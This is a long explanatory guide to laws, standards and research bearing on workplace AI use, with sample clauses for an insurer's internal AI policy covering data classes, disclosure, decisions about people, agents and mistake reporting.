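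In the United States, the privacy law HIPAA requires a hospital to have a particular kind of contract with any supplier that handles patient information for it. A nurse who pastes patient notes into a personal chatbot account is using a supplier with no such contract, even if the hospital's AI policy allows chatbots. Colorado exempts organisations covered by HIPAA from most of its new law, except when they make decisions about employment. These organisations must still give patients a general notice that they use advanced technologies, and a fuller one if software helps decide who gets financial assistance.

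The Colorado General Assembly also wrote down that using AI in a decision is no defence to breaking another law, so an employer is still responsible if its software discriminates. Courts would probably have applied this principle anyway.

### What NIST and ISO/IEC 42001 ask for

Published standards are voluntary unless a law or a contract makes them binding. The AI Risk Management Framework, which the American standards agency NIST published in January 2023, groups the work into four functions:

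1. **Govern.** The organisation sets policies, assigns responsibility, trains people, keeps an inventory of its AI systems and decides how to handle suppliers.
2. **Map.** It describes what a system is for, who will use it, whom it could affect and what its limits are.
3. **Measure.** It chooses tests for the risks it has found, runs them before and during use, and records the results.
4. **Manage.** It decides whether to go ahead, deals with the most serious risks first, and plans how to respond to incidents and switch the system off.

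Governing continues throughout, and an organisation can return to the other three whenever something changes. For the insurer's "summarise" button, mapping would identify the customer who gets a false statement about flood cover. Measuring would be the test on fifty old letters. Managing would be deciding which letters a handler must check against the policy and who can turn the button off. NIST doesn't set a pass mark for the test, so the insurer has to decide whether one wrong letter in fifty is acceptable.

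ISO/IEC 42001, published in December 2023, covers similar ground, but an outside auditor can certify an organisation against it. The organisation first defines which parts of its work its AI management system covers. Its leadership adopts an AI policy and assigns roles. Staff then assess the risks, assess the effects on people and society, and choose controls from a list of 38 in the standard's annex, with a written reason for each one they include or leave out. The organisation provides the resources and training, runs the controls and keeps evidence that it did. It then audits itself, has management review the results, and corrects what went wrong.

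A certificate confirms that this process exists and operates within the defined scope, but not that any particular use of AI is safe. An auditor could rightly certify the insurer because it had assessed the risk of false summaries, trained its handlers and logged the flood cover error, even if handlers kept sending wrong letters at a rate management had accepted. The scope can also be narrow. A firm could get certification for only the team that builds its customer chatbot, leaving out the sales staff who use personal accounts. Anyone buying from a certified firm should ask what the certificate covers.

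An ISO/IEC 42001 certificate does not establish compliance with the AI Act. Only standards that the EU has adopted as harmonised standards create a legal presumption that a system complies. As of October 2026, the European Parliament counted one such standard for high-risk AI, which is separate from ISO/IEC 42001. ISO/IEC 42001 can still be useful, because an organisation with a risk process, named roles and an incident log has done a good part of the work that the high-risk rules will require.

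### A recruiter that screens CVs

Consider a recruitment firm in the EU with 300 staff. It buys a specialist tool that scores CVs and ranks candidates for its clients' vacancies. Recruitment is on the AI Act's list of high-risk areas. The Act exempts some minor uses in those areas, such as narrow procedural tasks, but never a system that profiles people, and scoring candidates from their CVs is profiling. The firm needs roughly these documents:

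| Document | Why | When |
|---|---|---|
| Record of what it does with candidates' data | GDPR | Now |
| Data protection impact assessment | GDPR, since the scores can cost someone a job | Before screening starts |
| Supplier contract | GDPR, to limit what the supplier does with the CVs | Now |
| Notice to candidates | GDPR, with a further duty under Article 26 to tell them about the high-risk system | Now, expanded by December 2027 |
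| Instructions for the people who review the ranking | GDPR's limits on fully automated decisions, and later Article 26 | Now |
| List of staff training | Evidence of measures under Article 4 | Now |
| Supplier's instructions, log schedule and incident procedure | Article 26 | December 2027 |

The firm and its clients also have to agree in their contracts who answers a candidate's complaint. The firm probably doesn't have to do the separate fundamental rights impact assessment in Article 27, which is mainly for public bodies, private firms that provide public services, and some lenders and insurers. If it did, the Digital Omnibus would let it reuse parts of its data protection assessment.

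The reviewers' instructions are the hardest to write. Suppose 2,000 people apply for a job and a consultant chooses the shortlist by reading the 50 applications with the highest scores. Nobody has looked at the other 1,950. The GDPR generally forbids decisions with serious effects that are based solely on automated processing, unless an exception such as explicit consent applies, and those 1,950 rejections look very much like such decisions. Reading the remaining applications at two minutes each would take 65 hours.

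The firm may still be making an automated decision if it passes the ranking to a client. In a 2023 case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice held that producing a credit score is itself an automated decision if the lender relies heavily on it. A court might well apply the same reasoning to a ranking that a client follows. The firm has to either read more CVs or rely on an exception, which would mean giving candidates a way to have a human reconsider the decision. Its documents should record which it chose.

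If the supplier first sold the tool before December 2027, the firm may be exempt from the last row of the table for a while under the rule for older systems. But the firm would gain little from this exemption, because the GDPR already requires most of the rest of the table.

A consultant who ranks candidates in a general-purpose assistant could create a much bigger obligation for the firm. Like the council whose benefits clerk assesses claims in a chat assistant, the firm could then count as a provider, and once the high-risk rules apply it would have to produce technical documentation for a model it didn't build. Under the amended Article 25, the original supplier doesn't have to help if it has clearly specified that customers must not use its system that way. The firm's easiest protection would be a sentence in its policy forbidding staff to score or rank candidates in the general assistant.

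With 300 staff, the firm is too big to be a small or medium-sized enterprise under the EU's definition, which requires fewer than 250, but it is probably a small mid-cap, a new category. The maximum fine for breaching duties such as Article 26 is normally €15 million or 3% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. For small mid-caps, the Digital Omnibus sets the maximum at the lower figure instead. If the firm's turnover is €40 million, its maximum falls from €15 million to €1.2 million. For the banned practices in Article 5, the maximum is still €35 million or 7% of turnover, whichever is higher.

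### What the rules leave open

Even with all these documents, the firm wouldn't know whether a consultant may use AI to summarise an interview, draft a rejection email or guess from a CV how long someone will stay in a job. The law bans a few tasks and attaches conditions to some others, and the organisation decides on nearly everything else.

Many professional rule-writers would call this sensible delegation. A legislator can't know what 300 recruiters do all day, and a statutory list of safe tasks would go out of date even faster than an employer's own. The missed deadlines for the EU's standards suggest that even specialists find it hard to define good practice for a few high-risk systems. The firm knows its clients and candidates, can test a use of AI on one team, and can reverse a decision within a week.

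One objection to such rules is that they reward paperwork. An inspector can confirm in ten minutes that an impact assessment exists, but would need days to find out whether consultants read the CVs they were supposed to. A firm with limited time will sensibly spend it on what the inspector can easily check. Even a complete set of ethics assessments at the Australian Taxation Office wouldn't have shown that its models were fair.

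Colorado's new law partly answers that objection, because it defines human review by what the reviewer does. The reviewer must consider the primary evidence, have the authority to overturn the decision, and not "default to the system output". The law also requires the employer to give an explanation to the person affected, who has the strongest reason to check it. A rejected applicant who learns that the software misread the dates of her last job can prove the error, whereas an impact assessment would probably not mention her case. However, she has to ask for the review, and the employer has to provide it only as far as is commercially reasonable.

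## What should an internal AI policy cover?

The law lets employers decide most of what their staff may do with AI, and an AI policy records those decisions. The sample wording below is for an insurer with 300 staff, an approved chat assistant, a "summarise" button in its claims system and plans for its first agent. The insurer sorts information into four classes: public, internal, confidential (such as customers' policies and letters) and restricted (such as medical reports and passwords). It keeps a register of the AI uses its working group has approved, with the conditions for each. Another employer would have different tools and classes but would probably need much the same fifteen clauses.

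### Scope, tools and data

The scope clause settles whom the policy binds, what counts as AI and who answers for the document.

> This policy covers employees, temporary staff and contractors, and any AI they use for our work, including AI features in other software. The operations director is responsible for the policy.

A common mistake is to define AI broadly and then attach duties that only make sense for chat assistants. The ICO's *Internal AI Use Policy* (2025), which Britain's data protection regulator wrote for its own staff, counts email filtering as AI. It also calls for a person to review all AI outputs unless a programme board agrees otherwise, which, read literally, includes the spam filter's decisions. A narrow scope avoids this problem and is easier to agree on. Nelson's *rust-lang/rust is adopting an LLM policy* (2026) explains how five teams working on the programming language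 Rust adopted rules for one body of code without taking an official position on AI for the whole project.

The next clause settles which tools staff may use, and through which account.

> Unless the information is public, you may use only AI tools on the approved list, signed in with your work account.

Policies often name approved products without specifying the type of account, so approving "ChatGPT" lets in personal accounts as well as the business version. The list of approved tools belongs in a separate document, with reasons. *Authorised AI tools*, from the small co-operative Agile Collective, asks for some background on each tool and an explanation of the decision, which helps the next person who wants something similar. It also warns members that a review could take hours, days or a week.

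The data clause matches information to tools.

> Check the information's label before you paste it, and follow the table below. If it has no label, treat it as confidential.

| Tool | Public | Internal | Confidential | Restricted |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Approved assistant, work account | Yes | Yes | Only for uses on the register | No |
| "Summarise" button in the claims system | Yes | Yes | Only for uses on the register | No |
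| Any other AI tool | Yes | No | No | No |

*Using AI in Support*, from GitLab, a software company that publishes its staff handbook, has a table showing which AI tools may handle which kinds of data. Only the company's own assistant may handle "Red" data, such as customers' personal details and passwords, while other approved tools may handle "Orange" data, such as internal documents. Staff who are unsure how to classify data must treat it as Red.

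An AI policy may need different rules for different modes of the same product. According to IDM's *FOI Reveals Finance AI Recordkeeping Rules*, Australia's finance department lets staff use the full version of Microsoft's Copilot with sensitive information in "work mode" but not in "web mode", so staff have to know which mode they are in.

A policy that forbids using AI with "sensitive" information should define the term. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* (2026), a study of freelance work, found that many clients banned AI on "sensitive topics" but rarely defined them, so freelancers had to guess what counted.

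### Permitted uses and the default

The uses clause sorts tasks into those that are freely allowed, allowed with conditions, or prohibited. DORA, a research programme on software teams, recommends these three groups instead of a plain yes or no. Staff see the organisation's use tiers in this form.

> You may freely use approved tools to draft, edit, translate and analyse public or internal information. If a use is marked "conditional" in the register, you must meet the conditions listed there. You must never use AI to infer a colleague's emotions, imitate a real person or invent a quotation.

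The middle group causes most of the problems, because its conditions are often too vague to check. For example, some of the freelancers' clients allowed AI if people used it with "common sense". A useful condition is specific enough to check, such as "compare the summary with the customer's policy before you send it".

The insurer also needs a default.

> If this policy does not mention a use, you may go ahead with public or internal information. For anything else, ask first.

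Employers often don't say whether staff may use AI in ways the policy doesn't list. Cautious staff then assume that an unlisted use is forbidden, and bolder staff assume it is allowed. DORA also describes both reactions among software developers. The Australian Government's *Managing access to public generative AI tools*, guidance for public bodies, favours enabling access where appropriate, partly to avoid driving staff to shadow AI.

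### Checking, disclosure and records

The checking clause makes one person answerable for each piece of work.

> Anyone who sends, publishes or acts on AI output is responsible for it. They must check it as carefully as its reader would expect, and compare every figure, name and quotation with the original.

A policy that requires "human review" should specify who does it. If a claims handler drafts a letter with AI and a team leader signs it, each may assume that the other checked it against the insurance policy. Oxide, a computer company, avoids this for software by telling engineers to review AI-written code themselves before asking a colleague to.

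An AI policy should address quotations specifically, because invented ones are easy to miss and do a lot of damage. In its *Editor's Note* (2026), the technology news site Ars Technica retracted an article that had attributed AI-fabricated quotations to a real person, contrary to the site's written policy.

Disclosure is harder to write well.

> Tell readers about any AI use that would change how much they rely on the work. If anyone asks whether you used AI, tell the truth.

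The most common mistake is to require people to disclose every use of AI. The freelance study found clients who set no threshold and demanded reports of even routine or minor uses. Such a rule is tedious to follow, and it penalises honest people if colleagues think less of those who admit to using AI, as Atlassian's experiment suggests they do. Oxide also objects that telling colleagues AI produced something can be a way of distancing oneself from it, which erodes trust within a team.

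Other employers require staff to disclose AI use only above a certain threshold, but this can also cause problems. The ICO doesn't ask staff to mention AI if they have substantially edited or thoroughly reviewed the output. Australia's Department of Finance has a similar exemption for routine drafts that a staff member reviews and approves. However, it also requires disclosure whenever content "could reasonably be mistaken for human-generated". A well-edited AI draft nearly always could be, so the same letter can be both exempt and subject to disclosure. The department asks staff to use sound judgement, so they would have to decide such cases themselves.

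A clause on copyright and records covers what staff publish and what they keep.

> Before you publish AI-made images, music, code or long passages, ask the legal team about copyright. If a chat shows how we reached a decision, save it in the case file.

The ICO asks staff to check that AI-generated content doesn't infringe anybody's rights before they publish it. Staff can't compare a text with every existing work, so a policy can more practically list the kinds of output that need a lawyer's review. Employers also tend to treat chats as temporary notes rather than records, which is especially risky for public bodies, since Dutch officials' chats can become public documents.

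### Decisions about people, new features and agents

The clause on decisions about people protects applicants, colleagues and customers.

> You must not use AI to score, rank or reject people, or to recommend action against them, unless the register lists that use. Someone with the power to overrule the AI must examine the evidence.

Many employers ban only "fully automated" decisions, so a manager who accepts every AI recommendation after three seconds still complies. The ICO goes further by requiring a way for people to contest the outcome of any decision that involves AI. Oxide lets staff use AI to help evaluate job applicants' materials, but not as a substitute for reading them.

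Another clause deals with AI that arrives in a software update.

> If an AI feature appears in software we already use, tell the AI contact and treat the feature as unapproved until it is on the list.

The Australian guidance notes that suppliers often build in AI features without explicitly notifying users. Employers can't rely on staff alone to spot them, because a feature that is on by default may process a customer's file before anyone notices it. The IT department should turn new features off until somebody has checked them.

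Suppliers can also change their terms without changing the software. GitLab's *AI Continuity Plan* describes how the company identifies suppliers whose new terms would let them train models on GitLab's or its customers' content, and how it would switch to another supplier.

Agents need the most detailed clause.

> An agent may read and draft. It may send, pay, delete or change records only if a named person confirms each action or the register allows it. Every agent must have an owner, a daily spending limit, a log it cannot edit and an off switch that its owner and the security desk can use.

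Much of this advice on AI agents follows the Government of Canada's *Guide on the Use of Agentic Artificial Intelligence*, which recommends read-only access by default. It also recommends that a person confirm before an agent sends, publishes, approves or spends anything, unless the impact is demonstrably low and the action is trivial to reverse. Each agent should have its own identity, so that staff can trace its actions, and a limit on how much it can do in a given time. The off switch has to be outside the agent. When an agent's owner leaves, the department should pause the agent, switch it off or give it a new owner. Without such a rule, agents could still be running on the permissions of someone who left a year ago. The Australian Government has a similar technical standard for agents, which covers switching them off quickly, undoing their actions and restoring the last safe state.

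Spending limits are easy to get wrong. Suppose the insurer lets an agent pay claims of up to £200. If the agent makes 500 wrong payments of £200 in an hour, the insurer loses £100,000 even though each payment is within the limit, so it also needs a daily limit on total payments.

Employers also describe what they intend an agent to do but forget what the connected software does. In an example from the Canadian guide, a team wants a customer service agent only to draft replies, but some replies automatically close the case in the ticketing system, so the agent closes cases that nobody has dealt with. In the guide's better version, this still happens during a busy period, but the system flags the closures immediately and staff reopen the cases. The log and the off switch therefore matter even when the permissions look right.

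### Questions, mistakes, training and review

The exceptions clause gives staff somewhere to go when the rules don't fit.

> The AI contact will reply to questions within two working days. The privacy officer may grant a written exception with conditions and an end date.

The ICO requires its programme board to approve any exception in advance. A board is well suited to reviewing a new system, but a claims handler who needs an answer the same day can't wait for its next meeting. Employers may also list too many contacts. The Department of Finance has separate ones for general enquiries, procurement, security and privacy, which doesn't help somebody who can't tell whether a problem is about security or privacy.

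GitLab's general acceptable use policy contains a good model of a written exception. Support staff may copy customers' Red data to their company laptops, but only for an active case. They must log what they do in the ticket and delete the data as soon as they resolve the case, which on a Mac includes emptying the Trash.

The next clause makes it safer to admit an error.

> Report a mistake the day you notice it. We will not discipline anyone for an honest mistake that they report promptly.

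Many organisations ask staff to report incidents but promise nothing to people who report their own. The ICO asks staff to flag incidents at the earliest opportunity, but the compliance section of its policy warns that violations may lead to dismissal and makes no such promise, which gives staff a reason to keep quiet.

Training comes before access.

> You must finish the basic course before you get an account, and the course for your role before you use AI on customers' files.

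Organisations typically take the shortcut of giving everyone the same course. *How Tech Workers Contend with Hazards of Humanlikeness in Generative AI* (2025) reports that workers complained that they lacked best practices for their roles. The Department of Finance requires a foundation course for anyone who plans to use AI, and expects managers to add training on how the rules apply to specific jobs.

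Last come the review date and version log.

> Next review: 1 June 2027. New in this version: you no longer need permission to translate internal documents.

An internal AI policy should set a review date and explain what each update changes for staff. Quanta Magazine's *AI Editorial Policy* provides for review "on a regular basis" but sets no date. The ICO has a date and a log of four versions between August 2025 and March 2026, but entries such as "Minor updates to tone and clarity" don't make clear whether staff have to do anything differently. IDM reports that between March and April 2026 the Department of Finance changed its procedure for using personal information with Copilot from registering the use to consulting the privacy team. Someone who had learned the March version would have followed the wrong procedure a month later unless the department pointed out the change.

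### Bright lines, judgement and guidelines

A clause works best as a bright-line rule when staff can see the deciding fact before they act and a mistake would be hard to undo. Clauses on tools and accounts, data classes, prohibited uses, decisions about people and agents' permissions meet both conditions. For example, a claims handler can check a file's label before entering it into a public chatbot, but can't retrieve the file afterwards. Australia's Digital Transformation Agency (DTA, 2025) sets such rules for public AI tools, telling government staff never to enter personal information or anything classified as OFFICIAL: Sensitive or above. The default, the training requirement and the deadline for reporting mistakes should also be fixed, since staff mainly need to know what they are.

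Checking, disclosure and most copyright questions suit standards that rely on judgement, because the right answer depends on the reader and the stakes. An internal agenda needs only a glance, while a letter refusing a claim needs a line-by-line comparison. A standard can still include fixed rules for the parts that don't vary, such as checking every quotation or never lying about AI use.

An absolute rule loses its value if the policy states it inconsistently. *Artificial Intelligence Policy* (2026), from the news organisation Coda, singles out the protection of sources as the one area with "no judgment call", and bars staff from putting conversations with sources into AI tools. Elsewhere it lets reporters use AI to transcribe interviews, which are conversations with sources. It also lets staff put material containing a source's identity into external tools if an editor approves. Each rule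 is reasonable alone, but a reporter with a recorded interview could use them to justify keeping it out of AI tools, transcribing it with AI, or asking an editor first.

The choice between "must" and "should" matters for the same reason. Most of the ICO's requirements for all users are worded with "should", including the rule to use only approved AI. The threat of discipline implies that this rule is mandatory, but staff shouldn't have to work that out.

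A clear rule can be worth keeping even if an employer can't enforce it, because cooperative people still want to know what others expect. Some employers hesitate to write such rules, but the Rust Project's *LLM Usage Policy* acknowledges that many of its clauses are unenforceable and says that catching every violation isn't the aim. An employer that disciplines staff under such a rule will need evidence that they broke it.

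Material that changes monthly, or that only helps people do the job well, belongs in guidelines. This includes prompts, screenshots, awkward examples of each data class, and known weaknesses such as counting objects in photographs. Oxide keeps practical details about using its tools in a separate internal document. GitLab's *AI in Developer Experience*, written for one team, encourages people to share useful prompts and techniques and refers them to the company's policy for the binding rules. Rewording a rule in a guideline creates a second version that somebody will eventually forget to update.

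### Six requests at the insurer

The sample policy settles some requests at once and leaves others to a person:

| Request | What decides it | Answer |
|---|---|---|
| Summarise a regulator's published report on flooding | Public information | Yes, in any tool |
| Summarise a customer's policy for a reply | Confidential information, listed on the register as conditional | Yes, if the handler compares the summary with the policy |
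| Have the assistant read scanned medical reports aloud to a blind claims handler | Restricted information | No, unless the privacy officer grants an exception |
| Turn a team leader's notes into a colleague's annual appraisal | Confidential information, not on the register | Ask first |
| Continue a settlement call that a customer's lawyer has joined with an AI note-taker | Nothing | No answer |
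| Let an agent email customers whose claims lack a document | Agents clause | Not until the working group approves it |

The first two take seconds. The table rules out a tool for the claims handler who needs the medical reports read aloud, but the handler can request one under the exceptions clause. The privacy officer might approve, for six months, a reading tool that runs entirely on the handler's own computer, and tell the working group to find a permanent solution. The officer should also check disability law, which may require the employer to provide an accommodation.

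Even a carefully worded policy can leave cases like the appraisal unclear. By default, the team leader asks the AI contact, who has to decide whether writing an appraisal counts as a recommendation against somebody. Turning "missed two deadlines" into a polite paragraph probably doesn't. But the assistant might add that the colleague "needs close supervision", which the notes never mentioned, and that could affect the colleague's pay. The contact could allow the tool to reword the notes, provided the team leader deletes any judgement it adds.

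The policy doesn't cover the note-taker, because the scope clause applies to AI that staff use and this tool belongs to the lawyer. Even the default doesn't apply, and the handler can't wait two working days while the lawyer is on the line. A sensible handler would treat the note-taker as a recording device, follow the insurer's existing rules on recorded calls, and tell the AI contact afterwards. The contact records a ruling with a reason, and the owner adds a sentence to the policy if the question keeps coming up.

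If the email agent writes 400 emails a day and a person spends 20 seconds confirming each one, the checking takes more than two hours. The working group might let the agent send one fixed reminder without confirmation, up to 50 an hour, and require a person to confirm anything else. It would also have to decide whether an email warning a customer that a claim will lapse counts as action against that customer, because the clause on decisions about people doesn't settle that. The group could restrict the agent to polite reminders and leave warnings to staff until it has seen how well the reminders work.

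### What published policies include and omit

Kaffee, Atanasova and Rogers (2025), in *Local Differences, Global Lessons*, compared the AI policies of ten European news organisations and ten European universities. They coded each document for the uses it suggests and the warnings or rules it contains. These are the numbers that raised each topic, whether as a warning or as a binding rule:

| Topic | News organisations | Universities |
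|---|---|---|
| Human oversight | 10 | 8 |
| Declaring AI use | 9 | 8 |
| Factual accuracy | 6 | 9 |
| Privacy and sensitive data | 5 | 9 |
| Copyright | 5 | 8 |
| Bias | 5 | 5 |
| AI training | 3 | 7 |
| Environmental impact | 0 | 3 |

In the paper's text, which differs slightly from its table, ten news organisations require declaration and four have rules on sensitive data. Either way, about half of the newsrooms' AI policies didn't mention sensitive data, although protecting sources is central to journalism. Some newsrooms probably cover it in older confidentiality rules, but reporters would then have to realise that those rules also apply to chatbots.

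Kaffee and colleagues kept a code for any topic that at least two organisations in the same field raised, but no code covers agents, exceptions or the reporting of mistakes. The policies date from 2025 or earlier, when few newsrooms would have had agents. That could explain why agents are missing, but not why the reporting of mistakes is. Hardly any of the policies defined AI.

The sample can't show how common AI policies are, because the researchers chose organisations that had published one. They had to check 27 universities to find ten with a published policy.

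Organisations in the same field also made opposite choices. The news agency ANP and Der Spiegel allowed AI to generate articles under human supervision, while the Financial Times, Le Parisien and Süddeutsche Zeitung reserved articles for human writers. An employer that copies a competitor's policy may therefore copy decisions that don't suit it. Copying was most tempting at the beginning. The Wall Street Journal's head of newsroom AI told the Columbia Journalism Review that very few guidelines existed when the paper wrote its first draft in 2023, and that Wired's early example had motivated the paper.

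The largest collection, *IGGA* (Jiao, Afroogh and colleagues, 2025), covers companies. It contains 160 guidelines and policy statements on generative AI from 14 industries, gathered from company websites and news sources up to November 2024. The documents total 104,565 words, or about 650 each, but many may be public statements whose internal versions are longer.

IGGA is less useful for finding out what the companies decided. Jiao and colleagues counted frequent words and measured how similar the vocabulary was between industries, on a scale from 0 (no shared terms) to 1 (the same terms in the same proportions). Scores ranged from 0.26 between construction and language translation to about 0.7 for industries such as information technology and publishing. But similar vocabulary doesn't mean similar rules. The researchers first removed common words using a standard list that includes "not",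 so "staff may enter customer data" and "staff may not enter customer data" would score as identical. Somebody would have to read the 160 documents to learn which clauses they contain.

Three recent documents show how much employers still differ. MLex's *UK data watchdog shares its own AI use policy* (2025) reports that the ICO published its policy partly to give other organisations confidence, so it is likely to be copied. The other two come from Coda and Oxide:

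| | ICO (regulator) | Coda (newsroom) | Oxide (computer company) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitive data | Only with internal permission | Nothing that could identify a source in external tools | Only if the provider won't train on it |
| Telling others about AI use | Label work that is wholly or substantially AI-generated | Note material use in the editorial record | No general duty |
| Agents | Explained in an annex, without specific permissions | Not mentioned | Not mentioned |
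| Protection for honest mistakes | None | None | None |
| Next review | August 2026 | Every six months | No date |

None of the three commits to protecting people who report their own errors, though such a commitment would be easy to write. The ICO requires a way to pause or stop any AI system it deploys, which would cover an agent, but sets no limits on what an agent may send or spend.

### One page or thirty

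Policy writers disagree about how long a policy should be. Coda's has about a thousand words, while the ICO's document runs to about thirty pages with its annexes.

The case for a short policy is that people will read it. If reading a page takes two minutes, the insurer's 300 staff would spend 10 hours in total on a one-page policy and 300 hours on thirty pages. If each question the short version leaves open takes half an hour of the employee's and the AI contact's combined time, the long version would save time only if it prevented more than 580 questions a year, about two per employee. In practice many staff wouldn't finish thirty pages and would ask the questions anyway.

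The argument for a detailed policy is that short ones often leave decisions to the reader. *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission* attributes freelancers' systematic misreading of clients' policies partly to ambiguous wording. A phrase such as "human judgment" is short but gives no specific instructions.

This argument is mistaken because a policy's length doesn't determine how much discretion it allows. The Stanford Daily's *Newsroom Policy on the Use of Generative Artificial Intelligence* is blunt and strict, and its ban on AI editing names the grammar checker Grammarly. Oxide's document has more than two thousand words, but it consists mostly of reasons and standards for judgement, because the company thinks AI is changing too fast for "static prescription". Oxide says it selects strong writers when it hires, so it can expect them to know what good work looks like. An insurer can't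 expect the same of a temporary worker who will be handling customers' letters two days after starting.

Much of the disagreement disappears once the employer separates the rules by who needs to read them. The ICO directs all its staff to one section of about three pages, and most of the remaining rules are for people who buy, build or introduce AI systems. The sample clauses for the insurer come to about 430 words, or roughly one page plus the data table. The detail is in the approved list, the register and the guidelines, which a claims handler opens only when a task requires it. Somebody has to keep the register current, because staff will get the wrong answer if it still lists last year's tools.

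## Do written rules change what people do?

A claims handler can read the insurer's page of rules and then carry on as before. MemberOrg asked in its poll who referred to the guidelines, which doesn't show whether they followed them. Most research on AI policies measures how much people use AI, which matters to an employer that has paid for licences. But a rule against putting medical reports into a chatbot works by preventing something, and hardly anyone has found a way to count how often that happens.

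### Encouragement, tools and training

The best data on use come from Denmark. For *Still Waters, Rapid Currents*, Humlum and Vestergaard (2026) worked with the national statistics office to survey workers in 11 occupations where chatbots are especially useful, such as accountancy, teaching and software development. They invited 115,000 workers, and about 25,000 from 7,000 workplaces answered in November and December 2024. The researchers linked these answers to official records of pay, hours and jobs.

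About 43% reported that their employer encouraged chatbots, 21% that it allowed them and 6% that it prohibited them. The rest presumably had no policy or didn't know of one. Use varied widely with what the employer had done:

| What the employer did | Workers who had used a chatbot at work |
|---|---|
| None of the three measures | 41% |
| Provided a business chatbot only | 57% |
| Provided training only | 69% |
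| Encouraged use only | 76% |
| All three | 93% |

Daily use was 7% in the first group and 28% in the last. These estimates compare people of similar age, gender and experience in the same occupation.

Nobody assigned employers to these groups at random, and Humlum and Vestergaard call the comparison descriptive. Firms with keen staff may be more likely to encourage them. The pattern held when the researchers accounted for each firm's size, age and productivity, and for the detailed tasks each person did. Keen users may also be more likely to notice encouragement, but the results held when the researchers checked what coworkers said about the employer's policy. Enthusiastic bosses may still both hire enthusiasts and write encouraging policies, so the gap between 41% and 93% probably overstates the effect of the measures.

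The 41% is as important as the 93%. It is the share of workers who had used a chatbot at work even though their employer had taken none of the three steps, whether that employer allowed chatbots, banned them or said nothing. The figure is two years old, so the share is probably higher now.

Training and business chatbots were associated with smaller reported benefits when the employer didn't also encourage use. Humlum and Vestergaard suggest that some of these employers wanted to prevent misuse, which fits their finding that ethics and compliance tasks were more common among workers who had received training. If so, a course that taught people to be careful would look ineffective in a survey about time saved. Time saved is also an unreliable measure of what the employer gains. In the official records, the researchers found no effect of chatbots larger than 2% on pay or hours, even at workplaces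 that encouraged their use.

### A clear position

Software teams that know their employer's position on AI tend to report getting more out of using it. In 2025 the DORA research programme surveyed almost 5,000 technology workers. In *Introducing the DORA AI Capabilities Model*, Storer and DeBellis (2025) report that a clear and well-communicated position on AI amplifies its benefits for individual effectiveness and organisational performance.

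DORA didn't measure the content of the policies, and Storer and DeBellis say that any position can be clear. But their description of clarity includes support for experimentation, which an employer with a clear ban would struggle to show. The finding is therefore a reason for employers to explain their rules, but it doesn't help them choose between strict and permissive ones. The same people also rated both clarity and performance, so someone who is happy at work may have rated both highly. Google, which publishes the research, sells AI tools to developers.

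### What staff learn from a policy

People can follow a rule on data without understanding it, but they will handle unexpected cases better if they know what happens to the text they paste. In *Chat First, Worry Later*, Nirschl, Glas and colleagues (2026) tested how well 224 people in Europe who used ChatGPT for work understood this. Participants marked eleven statements about how ChatGPT handles data, based on OpenAI's published policies, as "true", "false" or "unsure".

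On average, participants answered 36% of the eleven questions correctly. Random guessing would have scored about half, although the researchers counted "unsure" as wrong. Nine in ten wrongly believed that OpenAI guarantees to anonymise personal information. Participants whose organisation had a policy on generative AI knew slightly more. The published correlation (0.15) implies a gap of about five percentage points, or roughly half a question. They also used ChatGPT for a wider range of tasks, by about two-thirds of a task on average.

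One explanation is that rules make people confident enough to try things. Nirschl and colleagues favour it, partly because participants who worried about privacy used ChatGPT less if they had no policy, while no such link appeared among those who had one. However, they modelled the two groups separately, which gives weaker evidence of a difference than testing for one directly. They also acknowledge that organisations that write policies may already be more alert to privacy. A bigger problem is that the survey included only people who used ChatGPT. It missed anyone who had read a policy and stopped using ChatGPT, so it couldn't have found that policies reduce use.

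The researchers also compared rules about who may use AI with rules about how to use it, and found no clear difference in how people used ChatGPT. Only 103 participants had any policy, so the study could easily have missed a moderate difference. The answers date from early 2024, when OpenAI's ChatGPT plan for businesses was about five months old and few participants would have had it.

### How people read the wording

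Staff can't follow a rule they have misread. In the last stage of *Better Ask for Forgiveness than Permission*, 100 freelancers each read five policies written by real clients, ranging from no AI at all to full automation. They explained what they thought each policy allowed and what they would do under it. Their plans closely matched their interpretations, so they intended to comply, or at least said they did.

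Freelancers tended to think more AI use was allowed than the client intended when the client wanted little or none, and less when the client wanted a great deal. Part of this mismatch is unavoidable, since nobody can read a total ban as stricter than it is. But freelancers and clients also disagreed about what words meant. Freelancers considered drafting an email a minor task, while clients considered it a major one if the email went to a customer. A policy that allows AI "for minor tasks" would therefore let through the letters that an insurer worries about most. Freelancers who had already worked under an explicit AI policy were better at interpreting new ones, which suggests that practice on worked examples might help.

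Wording may also affect whether people are honest about using AI. *Wording Matters* (Mehreen, Yuan and Nithyanand, 2026) reports interviews with teachers and students about university rules. A rule that calls passing off AI content as one's own "academic dishonesty" could lead students to hide their use for fear of scrutiny. A rule that makes students accountable for inaccurate or biased content could encourage them to take responsibility and be open. Both rules hold students responsible for what they submit. The interviews recorded reactions to the wording, and a trial would be needed to test whether it changes behaviour.

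The closest thing to such a trial had discouraging results. In *Policy alone is probably not the solution*, Nahar, Omar and colleagues (2025) gave 124 graduate students, most of whom had worked in software or data science, a written policy on explaining AI systems to the public. The students had to design explanations for a device that uses AI to screen for diabetic eye disease. The researchers randomly varied the policy's length (one sentence, or that sentence plus a detailed list of requirements) and its stated purpose (dignity, cooperation between people and AI, or none).

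The wording made almost no difference. Students reported the model's accuracy whether or not their version asked for it, and rarely named the organisation responsible for the device, although every version asked for that. They seem to have written what came naturally and overlooked the rest. When the researchers asked them whether they had complied, many said they had when they obviously hadn't.

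In the next semester, 70 students got the detailed policy and lost marks if they didn't follow it. Compliance rose for almost every requirement, but only 47% explained how to report misuse or harm, and 20% listed the personal data the device had used. The explanations were hardly any clearer. About 86% of those meant for patients still required knowledge of machine learning, compared with 88% before. Nahar and colleagues describe students ticking boxes without engaging with the policy's purpose. The two semesters weren't a randomised comparison, and the second group also had clearer instructions about the audience, but that should have helped them.

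An employer's AI policy requires simpler things than explaining a medical device well. Checking a file's label takes no special skill, and enforcement might be enough to make people do it. Checking a letter "as carefully as its reader would expect" is closer to what the students failed to do, and stricter wording probably wouldn't teach a new employee how to check carefully.

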